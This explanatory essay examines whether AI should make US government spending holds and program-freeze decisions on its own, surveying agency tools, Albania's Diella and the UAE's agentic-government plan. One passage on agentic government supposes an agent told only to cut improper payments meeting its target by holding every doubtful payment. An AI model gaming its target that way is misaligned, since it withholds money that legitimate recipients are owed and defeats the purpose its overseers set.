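# Should AI Be Allowed to Make Government Spending and Funding-Freeze Decisions on Its Own?

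## How public money is released or stopped, and what AI does in that process today

Governments have long used computers to check payments before making them. Since 2025, US federal agencies have added AI systems, including language models such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, that search grant applications, invoices and audit reports for spending an official might want to stop. Only some of the AI uses on the federal government's 2025 list concern spending. The list has 3,611 active or planned entries, 70% more than the Biden administration's last list, according to Schneier on Security's *AI Use by the US Government*.

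The dispute is about whether AI should go further and make autonomous decisions, which would stop, cut or release money without a person approving them first. Some people would let AI act alone on public money. Others would require a human official to decide every time, and a third group would vary the official's role with the kind of decision. The kind of decision matters because US grant money passes through several offices before anyone can spend it, and each office can stop it for different reasons.

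### From appropriation to payment

Federal money for running public housing, for example, begins with an appropriation, a law that lets the government spend a stated sum for a stated purpose. After Congress passes the law and the president signs it, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the president's budget office, must apportion the money before the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) can spend it. An OMB official signs a schedule that releases the funds to HUD, often quarter by quarter and sometimes with conditions.

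HUD then makes an obligation, a binding commitment to pay. *Notice of Award Obligation Letter, Public Housing Operating Subsidies* (2026), sent by HUD's Office of Public and Indian Housing on April 9, notified a California housing authority of its award and reserved HUD's power to suspend or terminate it in part or in full. A formula sets each authority's share of this money. When applicants compete for funding, the obligation comes only after the agency posts a notice of funding opportunity, reviewers score the applications, and an agency official, usually a grants officer, signs the award.

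The last step is disbursement, when the money is paid out. Recipients generally request money as they need it. A housing authority, for example, files a request through HUD's Line of Credit Control System, using one of the program forms listed in HUD's *Grant Drawdown Payment Request*. A certifying officer at the agency vouches for the payment, and the Treasury sends it. The payment system that the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) runs for its own grants and those of other agencies handled nearly 500,000 payments in fiscal year 2024, according to CBPP's *DOGE Interference in Federal Grantmaking Adds Burden, Uncertainty, and Risk*.

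The most recent change to how approved funds are paid out has added human review. Until 2025, recipients could usually draw these funds without explaining each request. The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), President Trump's cost-cutting office, changed that with a program called Defend the Spend. Advisory Board (2025) reported that organizations funded by HHS had to justify every drawdown, and federal officials had to review and approve each one by hand before payment. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the medical research agency inside HHS, has written the same procedure into its grant policy, and its staff approve requests in a dedicated system. *Grants Management*, a December 3, 2026 report from GAO, Congress's audit office, found that the new HHS review slowed payments and created difficulties for grantees.

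### Where the money can stop

The smallest stop is a payment hold, which delays one payment, or one recipient's payments, during a check. On November 1, 2026, the Education Department began requiring grantees to justify payments in up to 255 characters. If an official flags a justification, the grantee gets an email, adds an explanation and is then paid. Such flags may be rare. Using a similar process, the Labor Department had handled 7,600 payments worth $2 billion for Education Department programs since September 2025 and had asked for further explanation of six, according to a senior official cited in Higher Ed Dive's *Education Department wants grantees to ‘defend the spend’*.

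A hold can be much bigger and still concern a single recipient. HUD suspended disaster recovery funding to the US Virgin Islands in July 2026, after it found false certifications, weak fraud controls and improper payments at the territory's housing finance authority, as McNamara reported in *HUD suspends disaster recovery funding to Virgin Islands* (2026). (An improper payment is one that should not have gone out, or went out in the wrong amount, with or without fraud.)

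A program freeze stops all or much of a program's funding, no matter who receives it. OMB ordered one across most federal grants and loans in a January 2025 memo, which it withdrew two days later. Termination ends a grant or contract already awarded. DOGE's website lists well over 15,000 terminated grants, including humanities grants that DOGE staff had sorted with ChatGPT's help.

The president can also ask Congress to cancel an appropriation, which only Congress can do. While Congress decides, the Impoundment Control Act of 1974 limits the executive's power to withhold or delay the money (known as impoundment).

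Holding one payment and freezing a whole program are different kinds of decision, and the difference matters for whether AI should make them. An official who holds one payment is usually checking a fact, such as whether the contractor did the work or whether the invoice matches the contract. Documents can settle such questions, and if the suspicion was wrong, the recipient gets its money late. An official who freezes a program is deciding whether the country should keep paying for something Congress has already funded, such as opioid treatment centers. That is a judgment about priorities and legal power, which invoices can't settle, and it affects even recipients whose paperwork is in order.

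Some cases have features of both a freeze and a hold. In late July 2026 the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS) deferred about $867.5 million in Medicaid payments to California and $199 million to Minnesota. CMS is the HHS agency that pays the federal share of Medicaid, the state-run public health insurance for people with low incomes. National Law Review's *CMS Defers $1 Billion in Medicaid Payments* explains that CMS chose the claims partly by category, covering 14 high-risk services in Minnesota, but promised to release the money once the states documented the claims. The deferral resembles a freeze in how CMS chose the claims and a hold in how the states can get the money released.

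An earlier deferral in Minnesota, announced in February, began as a request for documents and became a permanent loss of funds. *Feds withhold $113M in Medicaid funds to Minnesota*, from CBS News, reports that CMS later denied nearly $113 million of the state's claims for a single quarter. John Connolly, the state's temporary human services commissioner, said the agency examined 330 claims out of more than six million, rejected 78 worth about $112,000, and extrapolated to the full amount. Most of the denied money was therefore for claims that no reviewer had opened. CMS calls the sample statistically valid, and Minnesota can appeal.

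### Five levels of AI involvement

Using AI to control spending can mean anything from showing a colored mark on a screen to stopping a payment. Suppose a housing authority asks to draw $40,000 for a roof repair, but the contract it uploaded allows only $31,000, and payments go out on schedule unless something stops them. The table shows how five arrangements would handle this request.

| Level | What the software does | What happens if no official responds |
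|---|---|---|
| 1. Flags | Marks the $9,000 mismatch on the official's screen | The full $40,000 goes out |
| 2. Recommends | Proposes paying $31,000 and holding the rest, with reasons | The full $40,000 goes out |
| 3. Acts after prior approval | Prepares the hold and the email to the authority, and carries out both once an official agrees | The full $40,000 goes out |
| 4. Acts unless a person objects in time | Notifies the official that the $9,000 will stop at noon tomorrow | The hold takes effect at noon |
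| 5. Acts alone | Holds the $9,000 at once and records the fact | The hold is already in effect |

The most important distinction is between levels 3 and 4. Level 3 requires prior approval, so if the named official is busy or on leave, the software's decision has to wait, whereas at level 4 it takes effect anyway. Levels 4 and 5 both produce autonomous decisions, and at level 5 people can only review them afterward, on appeal or by sampling.

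Assigning a tool to a level requires knowing the procedure around it as well as what the software can do. If an agency has a rule that flagged items wait, a flag alone can stop money. The software is still at level 1 on paper, but every false positive (a legitimate payment wrongly flagged) delays somebody's money until a person clears it. Where an official must approve every draw, as at NIH, the recipient goes unpaid if the official doesn't act, even with no AI involved.

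The levels also apply to systems that can stop funding for a whole program. At level 5, such a system could suspend the operating subsidy of every housing authority in the country because the program no longer matched a stated policy. Its software might be no more complicated than the software that caught the roofing invoice.

### What the current US tools may do

HHS uses AI to screen funding opportunities before it awards any grants. Katz and Cunningham, in *The Trump administration is holding up billions in HHS funding*, obtained a document listing nine steps that each notice of funding opportunity must pass. The first is an AI screen for words the administration finds unacceptable, such as "culture", "harm reduction" and "gender". An assistant secretary reviews the notice next, followed by the office of Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr., and OMB signs off last. A former senior employee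 of the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) told them that the agency used to send fewer than five or six notices a year to the department for review, but now sends all of them.

The process held up around 30 CDC grants worth about $728 million, and more than half of a projected $700 million at the Substance Abuse and Mental Health Services Administration. The AI probably caused little of this delay. The day after the reporters asked for comment, HHS began opening many of the delayed grants to applicants, which suggests that people were holding the grants and could release them. An HHS spokesperson said that the notices follow the standard review process.

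The screen flags words, so it belongs at level 1. But a notice must clear it before moving on, and Katz and Cunningham do not report who can approve a flagged notice, or how fast. If nobody routinely approves flagged notices, the screen stops them by itself, and program staff have a reason to avoid the words it flags. One CDC employee said that staff already draft notices so that nothing in them can be taken as support for diversity efforts, and tell applicants to do the same.

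The HHS office for children and families hired the data company Palantir to scan all grant applications for any that conflict with the administration's policies, according to an essay on Schneier on Security. The essay separates the policy from the software, since agencies are expected to follow executive orders with or without AI. It is more critical of the federal inventory, whose entries are seldom longer than a paragraph and don't explain how officials use the results.

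OMB wants a similar tool with a wider scope. FedScoop's *OMB eyes AI tool to flag grants* reported that at a House hearing in 2026, Representative Marie Gluesenkamp Perez asked OMB's director, Russell Vought, whether his office was building an AI tool to flag grants at odds with the president's agenda. Vought said OMB was working on such technology, but "certainly not to take the place of agency officials", who would make the determination. He did not think the government had awarded a contract yet, and he said the tool had flagged no grants. As Vought described it, this would be a level 1 tool, but he was stating an intention that a later director could change.

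A rule that OMB proposed in May 2026 would partly determine what officials do with the flags. Political appointees would review discretionary grants, perhaps $200 billion a year, before agencies issue them, and agencies would have wide latitude to suspend or terminate them afterwards, according to NCSHA's *Washington Report* (2026). MeriTalk's *OMB Pursues Major Overhaul of Federal Purchasing Rules, Government Systems* reports that an OMB official said in November the new rules would also clarify who has final approval. A temporary funding law bars OMB from finalizing the rule through December 11, 2026, according to Legal 500's *Preparing For The Next Phase Of Uniform Guidance* (2026). More than 100 organizations have since complained to Congress that other agencies, including HUD, are adopting parts of it anyway, Inside Higher Ed's *Coalition Warns Congress That Trump Is Changing Grant Rules*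 (2026) reports. Under the proposal, a person would still decide, but that person would be an appointee with very many grants to review and, if Vought's tool is introduced, a list of suspect ones.

The Labor Department's tool is the most modest of the group, and its limits are the most clearly stated. The department's Employment and Training Administration uses a "doc explorer" to search grant documents for anomalies, delays and compliance problems, and to produce quarterly performance reports that can be compared with what the award required. According to an internal document that FedScoop obtained, all findings are "advisory" and people make every decision, which puts the tool at level 1.

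HUD has a more ambitious plan to use AI to collect the invoice or contract behind every check a grantee writes to a vendor. Irving Dennis, the department's acting chief financial officer, told a Senate committee in July 2026 that HUD sends grantees roughly $77 billion a year and does not know how they spend it. *HUD eyes AI tool to review grant spending. Housing advocates have concerns* (Bracken, 2026) reported that Dennis called a pilot with 10 grantees a "great success" and gave September 30 as the launch date. A week before that date, none of the dozens of housing organizations and think tanks Bracken contacted had heard of the tool.

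The records HUD proposes to collect include itemized invoices, proof of payment and signed contracts, according to the housing trade group NH&RA. HUD expects the requirement will typically apply to grants awarded in 2025 or later. It estimates that complying would cost 30,000 organizations a total of about $8.8 million a year, or under $300 each. In the strongly critical article *HUD is Planning on Hobbling Federal Financial Assistance for Housing*, Hanes (2026) doubts that cost figure because it comes from a pilot with only nine grantees, by Hanes's count, and HUD has not published the results.

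The contracting documents that Hanes quotes describe using AI to detect possible fraud and waste, and automated workflows for compliance checks and price discrepancies. Those passages don't give the tool power to stop a payment. The tool looks at checks that grantees have already written, so it could not have caught the roofing invoice in the example before the money left the authority. Its flags could lead an official to hold the next draw, and HUD's award letters already allow a suspension. Hanes asks how HUD would handle false positives and finds no answer in the documents.

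No published source confirms that the tool launched on time. In mid-October HUD was still "in the process of rolling out" the tool, according to FedScoop's *Watchdog links HUD workforce cuts to delayed tech services*. The same article describes an audit in which HUD, which cut its workforce by 29% in 2025, did not respond to the auditors' requests for information.

The last tool analyzes audits of money already spent. Organizations that spend $1 million or more of federal money in a year must undergo an annual audit. In May 2026 HHS announced the Audit Enforcement and Risk Oversight initiative (AERO), which uses AI to analyze at least five years of these audits across all 50 states. The department said its remedies for recipients who leave problems unfixed include withholding payments, suspending or terminating awards, and refusing future funds.

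AERO comes closest to level 2 if its output ranks recipients for action, and otherwise stays at level 1. People apply the remedies. HHS's Audit Resolution Division follows up on the findings and makes sure the formal decision letters go out on time. Lawyers writing in National Law Review's *When the Auditor Is an Algorithm* argue that the AI is more than a search tool because it re-scores old audits, and that a hospital with a clean record could lose money because of a finding against its state. When asked about mistakes, Gustav Chiarello, the assistant secretary in charge, said officials were evaluating public reports, not uncovering new information, according to Associated Press' *The Trump administration expands its use of AI in the hunt* (2026). His answer does little to address the concern, because a language model can misread a public report as easily as a private one.

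None of these tools, as their agencies and the press describe them, has authority at level 4 or 5. There is also no public evidence that any government, in the United States or elsewhere, lets AI freeze a whole program on its own. That evidence is incomplete, at least for the United States. A week before the planned launch of HUD's tool for reviewing every grantee check, the tool was missing from the department's inventory of AI uses. An agency source told Bracken that the department was updating the inventory.

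## The case for letting AI act alone

Some officials and technologists want AI to work at levels 4 and 5, where a payment or a stop takes effect without anyone approving it first. *The Agentic State* (Ilves, Kilian and colleagues, 2025) gives the fullest statement of their view. It is a white paper on "agentic" AI, software that pursues a goal through many steps without a person directing each one. Its lead author, Luukas Ilves, is a former chief information officer of the Estonian government and was advising Ukraine's digital minister when the paper came out. The United Arab Emirates and Albania have since announced similar plans.

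These supporters mostly cite routine decisions that officials make in large numbers, such as granting permits, settling benefit claims and awarding contracts. Their four arguments concern speed, scale, consistency and bribery. Each relies on assumptions that fit some spending decisions better than others.

### Four arguments for autonomy

Speed matters because an agency can withhold money far more easily than it can get money back. Suppose HUD sends the housing authority in the earlier example its full $40,000, and the authority pays the roofer. To recover the extra $9,000, HUD has to demand repayment, deduct it from a later draw or go to court. A check before payment avoids the need for recovery, which is also why the Treasury screens payments before sending them. An official can do the check, but then every recipient has to wait, and GAO found that HHS's new review slowed payments. Software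 at level 5 could read the invoice in seconds, hold $9,000 and release $31,000 the same day.

This argument assumes that the problem is visible in the documents when the payment is made. It also assumes that a mistaken hold does little harm before someone lifts it, which is truer of a state government than of a small charity that needs the money to make payroll.

One argument for letting AI act alone is that no agency has enough staff to read every invoice, especially one that has cut its workforce, as HUD has. Officials extrapolate from samples instead, as CMS did in Minnesota's Medicaid dispute. Software could have read all six million claims and listed those that appeared faulty. Minnesota might well have preferred this, since it could have answered each listed claim.

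But an agency can use software to review every payment without letting it make every decision. If software flagged 1% of the nearly 500,000 payments the HHS system handles in a year, officials would have about 20 flags to check each working day, which a small office could manage. Flagging 1% of Minnesota's claims for a single quarter would produce 60,000 flags, or nearly 1,000 each working day. High volume is therefore a reason for autonomous decisions only where officials can't keep up with the flags, which is less likely when the tool produces fewer false positives.

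Two grants officers can also read the same invoice and reach different decisions because one is stricter or less experienced. In a speech marking 30 years of public procurement in Albania, published by the Albanian Government, Prime Minister Edi Rama said that thousands of people run thousands of procurements there each year, and that many of the failings come from a lack of expertise, not corruption. Ilves and colleagues expect AI agents to apply inclusive rules more consistently than people do and, with the right safeguards, to detect and correct unfair patterns.

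That requires a rule that someone can write down in advance, and software that gives the same answer to the same facts. Although their argument suggests they value consistency, Ilves and colleagues want a state that is "customised and personalised, not consistent and formulaic", with agents that keep learning from their results. An agent that adjusts its approach to hit a target may treat a claim in June differently from an identical claim in March. Software with a fixed rule avoids this, but it repeats any mistake in the rule for every recipient.

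Albania's government most often argues that AI would reduce bribery. Rama, quoted by Koha, called Albania "a country of cousins" in which it is hard to be fair and transparent. Software has no relatives to favor and cannot benefit from a bribe. If it also logs every decision, as Ilves and colleagues propose, officials have fewer chances to abuse their discretion. But the people who write the criteria and maintain the software can still favor relatives or take bribes, so this protects public money only if they are honest or outsiders can use the records to catch them.

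### How the agents would work

Ilves and colleagues describe a model in which an official sets a measurable target and an agent works out how to meet it. The agent splits the goal into tasks, collects data from different agencies' systems, decides each case and adjusts its methods as results come in. One of their examples is an agent that approves 90% of construction permits within ten days while enforcing zoning and climate standards. Another settles routine benefit claims from start to finish, with more than 97% accuracy and a plain-language explanation of each decision.

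Civil servants would set the targets, oversee high-value decisions and handle only the most complex or unfamiliar cases, which agents would pass to them. The paper calls this having humans "on the loop". Most of the decisions would be at level 5.

The arrangement depends heavily on the agent recognizing unusual cases. A 97% accuracy target allows up to 30,000 errors in a million claims, and an agent that misreads an ordinary-looking claim with high confidence is unlikely to refer it to anyone. The agent's goal matters just as much, because an agent told only to reduce improper payments could succeed by holding every doubtful payment, including many legitimate ones.

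In procurement, the agents would start before any tender exists, searching agencies' data for problems that a purchase might solve, scanning the market for suppliers and suggesting joint purchases when several departments need the same thing. They would then recommend a type of tender and help bidders with their proposals. Finally, they would negotiate by themselves, often with the suppliers' own agents, within limits the government sets on price, risk and service levels.

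Payment could be automatic too. Ilves and colleagues imagine a system that pays a contractor €0.38 for each kilometer of snow-ploughing it verifies, or releases a subsidy when a project reaches a milestone, "with no manual finance step required". Agents would then help create spending obligations and also pay them. The sums could be large, since Ilves and colleagues estimate that public procurement totals about $13 trillion a year worldwide, roughly a third of public spending, and think the share open to procurement could rise to well over half.

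They propose controls under which each agent would carry credentials showing whom it may act for, on which tasks and for how long. A public registry would record each agent's scope and include a way to shut it down. They leave some of the hardest questions open, such as when an agent's output counts as a legitimate public act and whether a government-owned agent could run a whole procurement autonomously. They also ask whether, in some fields, insisting on human review, rather than going without it, should need justifying.

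A second edition followed on October 9, 2025, with more than 20 contributors and twelve areas of government, up from ten, according to HaystackID's article *The Agentic State*. It covers public finance as a separate area and includes outcome-based pricing, in which a government pays for results rather than hours or equipment. An online summary, *Vision Paper*, adds that the legal framework would link agents' actions to authorized human officials and that citizens could appeal. This would make it clearer who is responsible, but it wouldn't require officials to approve actions in advance, so an official could be answerable for thousands of payment holds without having seen any of them.

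Not everyone who favors AI agents in government argues for letting them act alone. The Inter-American Development Bank's *From AI Assistants to AI Agents* (2026) suggests that governments could delegate processes to agents and concentrate on oversight and decision-making.

### The Emirates' two-year plan

Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid Al Maktoum, the UAE's prime minister and ruler of Dubai, announced in April 2026 that half of the government's sectors, services and operations would move to agentic AI within two years. Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI* describes the purpose as "autonomous execution and decision-making" and lists lower costs, higher productivity and faster services as the expected benefits. Computer Weekly quoted the sheikh as saying that AI is no longer a tool because it "analyses, decides, executes and improves in real time".

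The announcement names no budget, payment or procurement decision that AI would take over. In May the cabinet approved a list of services for the first phase and a training program for 80,000 federal employees, the Dubai Media Office reported. The services are grouped into four categories, for citizens, residents, businesses and the general public. Some of them might involve paying a benefit or a subsidy, but the categories alone don't show whether an AI agent could approve or refuse one.

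Work since then has been mostly preparation. More than 100 federal officials met on August 9 to launch the project's strategic workstream under the principle "human leads, AI enables", according to Noqta's *UAE Starts the Clock on Agentic Government* (2026). Al Hammadi's *UAE targets 50% of government services and operations* described a workshop for officials still building the technology and data infrastructure. The August principle fits levels 1 to 3 better than the promise made in April does. Both could be true if they apply to different decisions, but then it matters most which decisions the agents will get.

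The government will also assess ministers and directors general on how quickly they adopt the new standards. It plans to introduce the agents in phases and measure their performance as it goes. But a minister whose rating depends on speed has a reason to move services to the agents before anyone knows how often they wrongly refuse a payment.

### Albania's AI "minister"

Albania's plan is explicitly about public money. Its AI system, Diella, began in January 2025 as a chatbot on e-Albania, the government's online services portal. That September, Rama presented it as a cabinet member that would oversee all public procurement contracts. Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025) reported the promise that Diella would be immune to bribes, intimidation and favoritism, and that tenders would be "100 percent free from corruption". Diella never sleeps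 and has no personal interests, Rama said, as quoted in MIR Online's *Transparent, Incorruptible—and Unaccountable?*

Diella isn't legally a minister. Albania's constitution requires every member of the Council of Ministers to be a natural person, as DW's *Edi Rama wants you to trust Diella, Albania's AI minister* (2025) explains. The decree appointing Rama as prime minister made him responsible for the "establishment and functioning" of an AI ministry called Diella, according to Euronews Albania's *President Begaj Decrees 16 Ministers of the Rama 4 Government*, and the later decree naming the ministers left Diella out. Fortune (2025) reported that opposition lawmakers believe the program is a way for the government to hide graft. Periskopi's *Berisha sends “Dielle” to Constitutional* reported that the opposition Democratic Party said it would take the decree to the Constitutional Court.

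The decree makes the prime minister responsible for the system, but that means the country's most powerful politician controls the software that is supposed to keep politics out of tenders.

There is no public evidence that Diella has decided a tender. A month after Diella's appointment, DW found no sign of a real decision-making role, and Besmir Semanaj, an information technology specialist, called Diella "just a chatbot, not an autonomous system". The timetable for AI-run procurement has also slipped. A2 CNN's *From zero capacity, procurement with 360-degree artificial intelligence* (2025) reported that in March 2025 Rama wanted it in place by the end of 2026, with no human contact in 95% of the process. Gazeta Tema's *AI procurement system could be tested next year, PM says* (2026) reported that by July 2026 he expected a first test in 2027 and possible use from 2028.

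In November 2026 Rama announced a second AI system for procurement, Gjoni, which would appear "soon", according to Albeu's *After “Diella,” “Gjoni” is created*. The centralized procurement model he presented that month has more modest uses for AI, which Albeu's *Rama për modelin e ri të prokurimeve* lists as analyzing risk, preparing documents and keeping a virtual file on each business, so that bidders no longer have to gather paperwork.

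Even the finished system may not act alone. In his anniversary speech Rama said that "the final decision will continue to be made by the competent commission", using the information Diella provides. That would put Diella at level 2. He was responding to critics, including former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, who had warned that people can manipulate algorithms. Rama answered that every step would be auditable and that anyone could check the process by hand. This is a real safeguard, but it doesn't require autonomy, because a tool that only makes recommendations can keep the same records. The bribery argument also counts against the commission, because bidders can bribe the people who make the final award.

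The agency that built Diella, the National Agency for Information Society (AKSHI), is the subject of a corruption case. Tirana Times' *AKSHI Director Arrested in Major Corruption Probe* (2025) reported that investigators took action against eight people in December 2025, including the agency's director and deputy director. Prosecutors accuse senior officials of rigging tenders for a criminal group in return for kickbacks, according to IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026). They also suspect that a technology entrepreneur was kidnapped to make him drop his appeals against more than a dozen AKSHI tenders. As of August 2026, prosecutors had not indicted any of the accused, and Diella's development was not among the suspect tenders.

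The accusations are unproven, but the alleged method weakens the bribery argument. Prosecutors suspect that the director and deputy director favored certain companies through unlawful tender criteria, according to Albeu's *Former AKSHI director Mirlinda Karçanaj appears at SPAK over tender case*. Software that scored every bid perfectly against such criteria would have chosen the favored company and left a log with no sign of wrongdoing. An open record helps only if losing bidders dare to use it, and the alleged kidnapping was an attempt to stop one from doing so.

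### Announcements and results

Critics can fairly object that these schemes are still only announcements. Albania has not yet run its first test. The milestones the Emirates announced between April and August were a list of services, a training program and meetings. Neither scheme has produced figures on how often an AI system stops the right payment or picks the right bidder.

Supporters can reasonably reply that a missing result isn't a bad one. A careful government ought to test a tender system a year before using it, and the delay in Albania may reflect that care. Albania also has some working technology to build on. *AI in public Procurement* (Brojka, 2026) notes that the country offers 95% of its public services online and has used AI to translate its laws and align them with those of the European Union, although translating a law is very different from judging a bid.

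The stronger reply is that the four arguments depend on whether software can apply a rule to a payment accurately, not on Rama or the Emirates. An agency can find that out without giving the software any power. The software could record which payments it would have held while officials decide as usual, and the agency could then compare the two. Ilves and colleagues similarly recommend that governments try out changes in a live copy of critical systems before making them.

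That reply is enough to justify trials, but not handing over authority now. Ilves and colleagues acknowledge that even the most digitally advanced governments are only beginning to experiment, and that many AI projects, as governments and companies now run them, are bound to fail.

### What would have to be true for program freezes

An autonomous program freeze is much harder to justify than the $9,000 hold. Speed would justify it only if losses could spread through a program faster than an official could respond. If a fraud ring filed thousands of false claims overnight, for example, an automatic stop that lasted until officials arrived in the morning might be sensible. But a decision about whether a program still fits the government's priorities can wait until officials meet.

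Scale would be a reason to let AI decide on freezes only if officials had too many to consider themselves. That is unlikely, because freezes apply to programs, and a department has far fewer programs than invoices. A freeze also stops money for recipients whose paperwork nobody has faulted, so it makes no use of the software's main advantage, which is that it can read every claim and judge each one separately.

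The argument from consistency works only if someone with the legal power to do so has written a rule in advance that states when a program must stop. The rule could be based on a fixed rate of improper payments. A rule to stop programs "at odds with the president's agenda" would not work, because the software would have to make the policy judgment of what the agenda required.

For the software to reduce bribery, the few people who set its targets would have to be more honest, or more closely watched, than the many officials they replaced. One corrupt instruction to the software could stop every grant in a program, whereas a corrupt grants officer can misdirect only the grants he or she handles. A wrong freeze would also have to be about as easy to undo as a wrong hold. A housing authority that waits an extra week for its $9,000 can still repair the roof, but a treatment center that closes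 and dismisses its staff during a freeze may never reopen.

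## The case for requiring a human official to decide

The arguments for letting AI act alone all depend on how well the software works. Even if it worked perfectly and held only the payments it should, many opponents would still want a named official to agree before any money stopped, and their best arguments are the ones that would apply even then.

Much of the public criticism is about errors, and that part would not apply to software that made none. In April 2026 Ramos and Stojmenova Duh, a former UNESCO official and a former Slovenian minister of digital transformation, called the Emirates' plan reckless. They worry that an AI agent's mistake, unlike a caseworker's, can hurt thousands of people before anyone notices, as happened with automated systems in Australia's Robodebt scheme and the Dutch childcare benefits scandal.

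Even if AI made accurate decisions, supporters of requiring a human official would still have two objections. The first is that the decisions can be opaque. When Arkansas used an algorithm to set disabled people's home care, not even its creators could fully explain how it worked, and people who can't follow a decision can't tell whether it is correct. The second is that automated systems reverse the burden of proof, so that citizens must show the state is wrong, although Defend the Spend shows that AI isn't always the cause.

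Lawyers discuss these objections in terms of a right to a human decision. Shany's *From digital rights to international human rights* describes this right as emerging in international human rights law. *The right to human decision* separates three versions: a right to contest an AI decision before a human reviewer, a right to opt out and have a person decide, and a rule that keeps machines out of certain decisions entirely. The paper lists the United States, China, the European Union and the Emirates among those that have endorsed such a right. The Emirates' plan for AI agents could still respect the right if it is only a right to contest a decision, since that version allows AI to act first.

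*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) makes the stricter, philosophical argument that authorization is a relationship between people, so a chain of authority that ends in software "has not been traced to anyone". The argument applies to a "Non-Delegable Core" of governing decisions, including those that no one can specify well enough in advance, but not to every routine act. But in *A Right to a Human Decision*, Huq (2020) examined whether concerns about accuracy, participation, reason-giving and wider social effects justify such a right, and concluded that none of them does in general.

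### Spending money means ranking public purposes

More accurate software can't settle whether a government should cut opioid treatment to pay for flood defenses, because no data shows which one the country should prefer. In a democracy, the people who make such choices must answer to voters, who can vote out a president or a member of Congress but not an AI model.

*Artificial intelligence and democracy* (2025) concludes that algorithms should assist political decision-makers, not replace them. Noema's *Rescuing Democracy From The Quiet Rule Of AI* also warns against handing judgment to machines where the stakes are moral or distributive. Even Huq partly agrees, since he thinks a person might have a legitimate complaint if an algorithm settled a question of values, although he describes it as a complaint about using the wrong method. He also limits machine decisions to those that officials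 make in large numbers, with enough past cases to predict from, and few decisions to freeze a program would qualify.

One reply is that ministers already answer for decisions they never see. No health secretary reads every payment request, and voters judge the government on its overall record. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) takes this idea to its limit by imagining a model trained on a president's speeches, orders and posts. The model applies the president's likely preferences to every memo and permit, even on subjects the president has never considered. This might look like perfect accountability if the president and vice president are the only officials the whole country elects.

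Rozenshtein calls that conclusion absurd and fears it would lead to autocracy. A simpler objection applies to spending. Voters also elect Congress, and an appropriation is Congress's choice. Software that stopped programs based on a president's predicted wishes would let a forecast override a law. A president who wants to end a program can ask Congress to do so and take the blame. The reply about ministers is much stronger for payments whose purpose elected officials have already chosen.

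Formula funding is harder for opponents to answer, since it moves large sums with no official deciding case by case. Under the Social Security Act, the federal share of most Medicaid costs depends on a state's income per person:

federal share = 1 − 0.45 × (state income per person ÷ national income per person)²

The law sets a minimum of 50% and a maximum of 83%. A state with average income gets 55%, and one with income 10% below average gets about 64%. Few people would call this undemocratic just because no official considered each state's merits. A formula can also be more even-handed than individual judgment. Huq's example is the federal sentencing guidelines, which he calls a very elementary algorithm. After the Supreme Court freed judges from following them in 2005, differences between judges' sentences grew sharply and almost doubled in some places.

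So democracy doesn't require a person to decide every case. But Congress chose the Medicaid formula, including how much more to give poorer states. Anyone with the income figures can check the result, and the rule stays the same until Congress changes it. A language model asked whether a grant fits the president's agenda has to come up with its own ranking, and a different prompt might produce a different one. *Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* similarly argues that in circumstances no one foresaw, the people who wrote the framework can't be said to have made the software's decisions.

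The comparison also means this argument permits more autonomy than some opponents would like. Software could stop a whole program under a fixed rule, such as a limit on improper payments, if Congress had passed that rule.

### Reasons from someone who can change the decision

A government that stops someone's money owes them an explanation and a chance to respond to someone who can reverse the decision. *Regulating for AI Legitimacy* (2026) argues that accuracy is necessary but not enough for agencies, because their claim to govern rests on rules and reasons. In *The Algorithm Said No*, published in The Contrarian, Reuben Steiger describes due process as a reason, a chance to respond and "a human being obligated to listen".

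Steiger describes Robert Austin, who was living in his car in El Paso with his young daughter in December 2022. They qualified for food stamps, cash assistance and Medicaid, but Texas's automated eligibility system turned them down, and Austin couldn't reach anyone who could explain why. Even if the refusal had been correct, he still couldn't have learned the reason or asked for an exception.

The same problem can arise with the $40,000 roof repair. Suppose the roofer found rotten beams and the housing authority agreed to pay another $9,000, but nobody uploaded the change. The software would correctly find that the invoice exceeds the contract on file. The authority would need somebody who could review the new agreement, accept it and release the money. Solove and Matsumi (2024) warn that automated decisions often rely too much on quantifiable data and leave out other information.

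Huq replies that human officials often give poor reasons or none. Police stops and trial judges' rulings on evidence typically come without an explanation, and the law gives people no individual hearing on a general rule that affects them. Facing an official isn't always more dignified either, since a powerful stranger may judge someone hastily or dislike them. The spending cases in early 2025 support him. JURIST's *US prosecutor resigns over ‘pressure’ to criminally investigate Biden-era climate contract* (2025) reported that recipients of federal climate grants found they couldn't withdraw their money, although neither the bank nor the Environmental Protection Agency had notified them of a freeze.

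Human review can also make decisions worse. Huq cites studies in which probation officers who overrode a risk score made the predictions less accurate. He also describes how, in 2018, pressure from residents led Flint, Michigan, to give up an effective machine-learning tool for finding defective water pipes and return to human choices, which found far fewer. Psyche's *What should you do when a machine's decision does you wrong* raises the concern that appeals favor the well-off, since wealthy parents might contest their children's correctly low grades and win. Huq would replace the right to a human decision with a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", backed by testing of the whole system. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses this approach.

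This is a strong answer to the assumption that adding a person makes decisions more accurate, but a weaker answer to the principle. Officials' failure to give reasons doesn't show that recipients aren't owed any, and Huq concedes in a footnote that he may not have a complete response to the claim that a state's legitimacy depends on letting people take part. His argument is strongest where the law fixes in advance which facts count. If HUD never accepted late changes to a contract, even a sympathetic official couldn't release the $9,000. But if HUD does accept them, somebody has to judge whether this one is genuine.

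Under this argument, the recipient must be able to reach an official, but that official need not approve the hold beforehand. Software could hold the $9,000, explain the mismatch and give the authority the name of someone who would answer the next day. Steiger would go further and keep benefits in place until an appeal is over. That is easy to justify for a family's food stamps, but harder for a disputed part of a roofing bill.

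### Someone to question, discipline or sue

Ramos and Stojmenova Duh write that after every scandal over algorithms, people ask who was in charge and who made the decision. A legislative committee can question an official, a department can dismiss one, and an injured person can sometimes sue one, but switching off software punishes nobody. Having an accountable official matters even when the software makes no errors, because it may be applying an unlawful policy that someone should have to defend.

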